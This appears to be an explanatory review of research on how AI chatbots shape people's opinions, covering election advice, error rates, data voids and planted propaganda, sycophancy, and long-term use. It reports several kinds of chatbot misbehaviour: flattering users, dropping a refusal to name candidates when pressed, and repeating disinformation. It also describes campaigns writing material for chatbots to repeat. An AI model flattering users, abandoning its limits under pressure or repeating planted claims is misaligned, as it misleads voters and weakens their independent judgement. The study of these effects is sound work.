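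Some voters used chatbots, or considered using them, mainly for elections where they had no other source of information. Tyler Koch, a Californian, told Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) that he might use them for "more obscure elections where I don't have go-to resources already". NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* reports that Tyler Black of Nashville used chatbots for local candidates but not for House or Senate races. Other voters said the decline of local newspapers had left them fewer ways to learn about local races. A few interviews can't show how common this is, or how much the answers influenced anyone's vote.

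Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. When he asked about immigration in the Senate race, it told him that one candidate had published little on the issue and that it had avoided assuming she held the usual Democratic positions. Chatbots should handle missing information this way. A less careful one could have guessed her position, and Johnson would have had no easy way to tell.

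Voters can also give an AI source material themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that before voting in a school board election, David Rand, one of Lin's co-authors, gave an AI an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked who best matched his values. Friends who knew more about local politics agreed with his choices. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher similarly built a chatbot with access to California's official voter guide for the 2024 ballot measures.

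Voters who know nothing about a candidate still bring their values to a conversation with a chatbot. Rand warned that AI tends to describe candidates from the voter's own point of view, and Johnson similarly called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". A chatbot may therefore draw on an opinion the voter already has, such as a view on abortion, to give them a new opinion about a candidate they had never heard of. In doing so, it may also strengthen their view on abortion.

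For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reporters posed as New York voters with different politics and asked five chatbots whom to vote for in races including those for the state legislature. Chatbots are supposed to avoid recommending candidates, and all five refused at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list, every chatbot except Gemini named candidates who matched the voter's stated politics.

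### Wrong answers about how to vote

Most people have no opinion about when voter registration closes, so they are likely to accept whatever date a chatbot gives them. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, commissioned tests of seven AI tools on questions from voters. In October 2026, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled someone into a mistake such as missing a deadline. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained a clear error or a misleading claim.

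Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the type of question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have made errors about 7% of the time on average. When asked about voting in a Michigan congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

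Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had run some tests through an API, a direct software connection that bypasses the ordinary chat page, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared the two routes in an internal study and found similar results, though outsiders can't easily check that study. The dispute concerns how often Claude's ordinary users get wrong answers, and it doesn't affect the result for Copilot.

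Other researchers also found frequent errors, though their rates differ widely. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers from eight models, according to AFP. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) in London judged 29% of answers to general questions in English incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of those were only incomplete or unclear, and ISD put the share that could seriously mislead a voter at 12%. ISD chose states partly because their election rules had recently changed, which probably made the questions harder than average. IFPG's 5.1% includes only clear errors, so the rates differ partly because the groups counted different things as mistakes.

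The models Forum AI tested made more mistakes about how to vote than about candidates. For example, Gemini gave 3 November as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, although the correct date, a week earlier, was public. States publish their voting rules, so such errors probably come from chatbots using old or unofficial pages rather than from a lack of published information. The States United Democracy Center reviewed nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that AI tools directed voters to their state's official election site less than half the time.

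### Data voids and planted stories

When little reliable material exists on a question, anyone who publishes something about it can strongly influence a chatbot's answer. If the chatbot finds 300 pages about a senator, one misleading page makes little difference. But if it finds only three pages about a county commissioner, and her opponent wrote one of them, that page is a third of its source material.

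NPR reports that campaigns and influence operations now write material for chatbots to find and repeat, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, warns that a chatbot's answer about a candidate may reflect "who worked hardest to get into it". IFPG found that chatbots generally cited less trustworthy sources when voters asked about opponents' attacks on a candidate.

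The best-known suspected case is Pravda, a network of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages and have few human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard tested claims that the network had promoted, so its figure doesn't measure how often people get propaganda when they ask ordinary questions. Later that year, researchers led by Maxim Alyukov found that only 5% of answers in their tests repeated disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site. They concluded that chatbots cited these sites mainly where better sources were scarce, not because the network had corrupted the models generally.

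Reliable information can also be briefly scarce when a story breaks. In late October 2026, a circulating clip appeared to show a former student accusing James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. AFP's fact-checkers found that someone had probably altered the clip with AI, and it resembled earlier Russian disinformation. Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated the accusation when NewsGuard asked about it. Microsoft said there had been "limited reliable information available" at the time. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the clip, AFP tried the tools again and found that they cited those fact-checks.

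Chatbots did better on older falsehoods. The Brennan Center found that leading chatbots rejected well-known vote-rigging theories even when users kept insisting on them, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. This contrast fits the idea that chatbots need reliable material to resist a false claim, though the two groups used different tests. A false accusation made a week before an election may do damage even if it lasts only a few days.

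### Influence and accuracy

The weighting formula shows why errors could do the most harm to people who have no view. Suppose the chatbot bases its rating of the water board on one doubtful web page, so the rating should count as only half an observation. If the chatbot sounds as confident as usual, both residents will still count its rating as five. The newcomer should move 10 points towards that rating but moves 25, which is 15 too far. The plumber moves only 1.3 points too far, because her own evidence limits how much the rating changes her view.

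Someone who already knows a subject is also more likely to notice what an answer leaves out. A Marketplace reporter asked Claude about a campaign finance measure on the California ballot, and Claude described it as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought the measure was really about the influence of big money in politics. Someone new to the subject could have checked every fact in Claude's answer without realising there was another way to see the measure. Shu and colleagues' summaries were also accurate, but the slanted ones still changed people's opinions.

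The idea that AI influences people most where it is least reliable is an inference from separate studies. It is reasonable for data voids but may not hold everywhere. In IFPG's tests, results varied more between chatbots than between questions. Chatbots also made frequent errors about voting rules, a subject with a full public record. The election audits graded chatbots' answers but did not measure what voters came to believe.

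More encouragingly, Luettgau and colleagues found that British voters learned about as much from chatbots as from search engines. But they tested subjects such as climate change and immigration, where chatbots have a lot of reliable material to draw on. Chatbots might do worse on subjects with less of it, such as a school board race.

### Whether these opinions last

An opinion that someone forms from a chatbot's answer should be easy to change, because little else supports it. Suppose that after the newcomer raises his rating of the water board to 75, a neighbour tells him she rates it at 20. If he also treats her view as worth five observations, his rating falls back to 50, whereas the same view lowers the plumber's rating only from 51.5 to 50. But if no neighbour offers a view, the newcomer has no reason to change his rating from 75.

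How long such an opinion lasts may therefore depend less on how persuasive the conversation was than on whether anyone later disagrees. The Waterloo thesis on kidney markets and free trade found longer-lasting changes, which fits this explanation, but the study differs from the election experiments in too many other ways to confirm it. Shu and colleagues measured opinions straight after each summary, and most of Xu and colleagues' participants finished the whole survey in under five minutes, so neither experiment shows whether the changes lasted.

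Opinions formed from AI advice may not need to last to affect an election. A voter who reads about the candidates for county commissioner with a ballot on the table can act on a new opinion within minutes, before a neighbour or local newspaper can contradict it.

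## Whether people will choose an AI that agrees with them, and what repeated use does

In most experiments, researchers have chosen the chatbot and participants have talked to it once. Outside an experiment, people can return to a chatbot they like and abandon one that annoys them. If they prefer chatbots that agree with them, these experiments could understate how much AI hardens opinions, because the people it affects most might also use it most.

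### Liking and trusting agreeable chatbots

People prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that opposes them. In experiments on quarrels by Cheng and colleagues, people rated supportive replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. Those who discussed a real conflict with the supportive chatbot rated their likelihood of returning to it 0.61 points higher on a seven-point scale, an increase of about 13%. They trusted its competence and integrity more, and often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest".

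People also trusted a reply more, and were more eager to come back for another, when it was labelled as human-written, but the label didn't make the advice more influential.

In the political experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people also preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones, and chose them when they could. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, while one-sided facts made opinions more extreme. If the two effects do have separate causes, a company could keep the friendly tone people enjoy and still give them facts from both sides.

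These comparisons can't distinguish a preference for agreement from a dislike of opposition. Cheng and colleagues instructed their critical chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified, and few people would want to use such a chatbot again. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

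A second step removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, which made them plainer than an ordinary assistant's. The experiment therefore shows that most people prefer a chatbot that affirms them to one that doesn't, but not that they want more affirmation than ChatGPT already gives them.

### Whether people want even more agreement

To test this, Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot that was about as sycophantic as the average commercial model with one that was told to support the user's leaning. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a future conversation. The researchers acted on one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, so everyone had some reason to answer honestly.

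The more sycophantic version scored slightly lower on five-point scales, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. About 65% of people overall wanted the same chatbot again. This share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version, a small and only weakly significant difference. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised the share by 5.6 points, so the choice of model affected it much more than the added sycophancy did.

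| Study | Less agreeable option | More agreeable option | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Told to condemn the user's behaviour | Told to justify it | The more agreeable one |
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to disagree | Told to agree | The more agreeable one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral, with validation removed, or challenging | Told to affirm the user | The more agreeable one, for 54.6% of people |
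| Conlon and Schwardmann | No instruction to agree | Told to support the user's leaning | The less agreeable one, by a very small margin |

Together, the results suggest that demand rises with agreement up to roughly the level of today's assistants, then levels off or falls slightly. Conlon and Schwardmann think companies may already have found the level that users like best. But none of the four studies tested the whole range, and they used different tasks. People may want approval when they describe a quarrel and information when they calculate a tax bill. If so, the small fall in demand reflects the tasks rather than a general limit on how much agreement people want.

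One experiment tested a full range of friendliness, rather than agreement. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used steering to make five versions of a Llama model. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

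People found a moderately warm version of the Llama model the most engaging and likeable, and liked the warmest version less. On a scale from 0 (the unmodified model) to 1 (the warmest version), the peak was at 0.5. The typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3, so companies might still gain by making their chatbots somewhat warmer. This result makes a similar peak for agreement plausible but doesn't demonstrate it, because a warm chatbot can still disagree with its user.

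### Choosing a chatbot by its politics

None of these experiments let people choose between chatbots with different politics, so they can't show whether liberals and conservatives would choose different ones. Related evidence is mixed. In the Polarization Research Lab ratings, people said they were more likely to use models that gave neutral answers, suggesting that many don't want a partisan chatbot. But in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who read that ChatGPT was against their party became less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Both results concern what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do.

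People who choose a chatbot for its political reputation may not get the slant they expect. Americans saw xAI's answers as left-leaning in the Polarization Research Lab ratings, so a conservative who switched to Grok to avoid liberal answers might have found similar ones there, at least in 2025.

Political divisions could widen even if only some people chose chatbots that share their politics. Suppose liberals average 40 on some policy and conservatives 60, and people move a fifth of the way towards their chatbot's position, as Burn-Murdoch assumed. If everyone uses a chatbot at 50, the averages become 42 and 58, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. Now suppose a quarter of each side switches to a partisan chatbot, at 10 for liberals and 90 for conservatives. Those people move six points outwards while the rest move two points inwards, so the averages stay at 40 and 60. If more than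 a quarter switched, the gap would grow beyond 20 points.

This probably exaggerates the risk from default assistants, whose slant had no detectable effect on voters in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment. Sorting would matter much more if companies began selling chatbots designed to argue for one party.

### Weeks of conversation

A preference formed in one conversation may not last. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people initially rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm chatbots and grown to like the cold ones. A company that tests its chatbots only in single conversations will therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy a warm one a month later.

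But people can want to return to a chatbot that they enjoy less. By the end of the month, people with warmer chatbots were about 6 points more interested in AI companionship than those with colder ones, and felt sadder when conversations ended. In a parallel trial where participants had only one conversation, the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on their interest in companionship a month later. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of the people in the month-long trial as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warmer chatbot, one more would fall into this group.

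The topic of conversation affected people's reliance on the AI more than the AI's warmth did. Reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. People assigned to discuss emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed British policy, and the gap grew over the month. Warmer chatbots raised reliance by only 2.7 points. The people most likely to keep consulting an AI may therefore be those who bring it their personal problems, where it usually has only their side of the story.

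Ibrahim and colleagues tested agreement directly in a three-week trial. Participants had 12 conversations, mostly about things they had done or were considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it as the weeks passed, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. But their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, which is further evidence against the affirmation loop.

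The chatbot did change how people felt about other sources of advice. By the end, people using the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they didn't spend detectably less time with others. These differences are small, and the satisfaction measure was exploratory. They matter for opinions because friends and relatives are often the people who could tell someone they are wrong.

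Another of the team's experiments, with 592 people, suggests how an agreeable chatbot could lead people to talk less with those friends and so miss their objections. After one conversation with it, people thought they would need more effort to make a friend or relative understand their situation, and felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough.

However, in a further experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with a neutral chatbot. This supports the suspicion that much of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the chatbot that condemned people, although the two teams measured different things.

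Strong opinions on public issues also seem fairly stable over repeated conversations. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, had 770 Italian adults talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks, each on the same topic every time, which was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they still were of their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

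People who started out highly convinced rarely became much less convinced, yet many said the conversations had changed their opinion to some degree. Both can be true if, for example, someone changes their mind about the best way to cut emissions but still believes that climate change is serious. People may also say their opinion changed out of politeness.

The study doesn't establish the claim in its title that AI can persuade only "psychologically susceptible" people. Those who trusted AI more reported more change, but trust may not have been the cause. All 770 people talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show how their convictions would have changed without one. People first rated their convictions after the first conversation, so the ratings can't show whether that conversation had already weakened them. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four weeks, and those who disliked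 talking to an AI may have been the first to leave.

### Chatbots that move towards their users

People may not need to choose a chatbot that agrees with them if an ordinary one gradually adopts their position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues measured the opinions of both the person and the chatbot in a debate. They asked each American participant for a view on one of 50 everyday controversies, and told GPT-4o to argue the opposite for at least ten minutes. A comparison group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web.

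On a five-point scale, people's ratings changed by an average of 0.87 points after debating the standard chatbot, compared with 0.75 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot's position changed by 1.19 points. Among the 166 people who debated a chatbot, the person and the chatbot ended closer together without swapping positions in 133 cases, and in 89 of those the chatbot had moved further than the person. On average, the chatbot moved towards neutral without switching sides.

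This doesn't mean the people couldn't be moved. The difference of about 0.12 points equals 3 points on a 100-point scale, close to the extra 2.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for a conversation compared with a written message. The measures differ, because Jiang and colleagues counted movement in either direction, but their study was too small to reliably detect an effect of that size. The chatbot also started near one end of the scale, so almost any change would bring it closer to the user.

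A second version of the chatbot received the participant's personal details, including their opinions and reasons. Its position moved by 1.48 points, somewhat more than the standard version's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation made both the chatbot and the participants move more, but neither version had a significant effect on participants.

If a chatbot gives way like this, people who return to the same conversation could benefit less from its disagreement. On the first day it might raise three good objections to a man's plan. By the fourth, after he has rejected them all, it might be helping him carry out the plan. But Jiang and colleagues studied a single session, so they can't show how far a chatbot's position would drift over weeks.

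### Real conversations and the ratings people give them

Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use in 1.5 million Claude conversations. They looked for conversations that might distort people's beliefs, or in which people might let the AI make their moral judgements or take decisions that should depend on their own values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and severe cases of the other two kinds were even rarer. Users showed signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300.

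The rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle and health. In some conversations, Claude called a person "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's description. Some users asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and apparently sent them with little or no change. A few people later regretted sending messages that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me".

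In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. This adds to the experiments because nobody had assigned these users a chatbot or paid them to use it. But most users don't rate their conversations, and those who do usually can't yet know whether the advice was good.

Among the rated conversations, the share with at least moderate potential for harm also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Claude may have changed, people may have come to trust it more, or a different kind of user may have started leaving ratings.

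High ratings matter because companies can use them in training, as OpenAI did before it had to withdraw its GPT-4o update. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave the potentially more harmful answer a higher score. Asking raters to value honesty may therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

### How selection could reverse an average

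AI's overall effect could depend on who returns most often, even if the chatbot stays the same. Suppose 100 people each have one conversation with it about a policy. Afterwards, the views of 80 have moved two points towards the middle, and those of the other 20 have moved four points further from it. The average shift is 0.8 points towards the middle, so the chatbot would appear depolarising in an experiment.

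Now suppose those 20 people enjoyed the agreement and have three conversations each, while the others have one. If every conversation has the same effect as the first, the 80 people move a total of 160 points inwards and the 20 move 240 points outwards. The average movement is now 0.8 points away from the middle. It turns outwards once the 20 have more than twice as many conversations each as everyone else.

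The example probably exaggerates how effects add up, since certainty didn't rise from week to week in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for this kind of selection and found that participants weren't more likely to ask for AI advice on the tasks where it pushed them further towards their initial leaning. Participants preferred to use AI for complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and were less keen to use it for moral ones. People who used AI at least weekly in their own lives moved back from their leanings more than people who used it less often (p = 0.02), which is the opposite of what the example assumes.

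Those results come from decisions such as how much to save or invest. In other experiments, on politics and family quarrels, people chose agreement. The researchers also fixed the number of conversations, so participants could choose only which tasks to discuss with the AI. The experiment couldn't show whether people whose views a chatbot makes more extreme come back to it more often.
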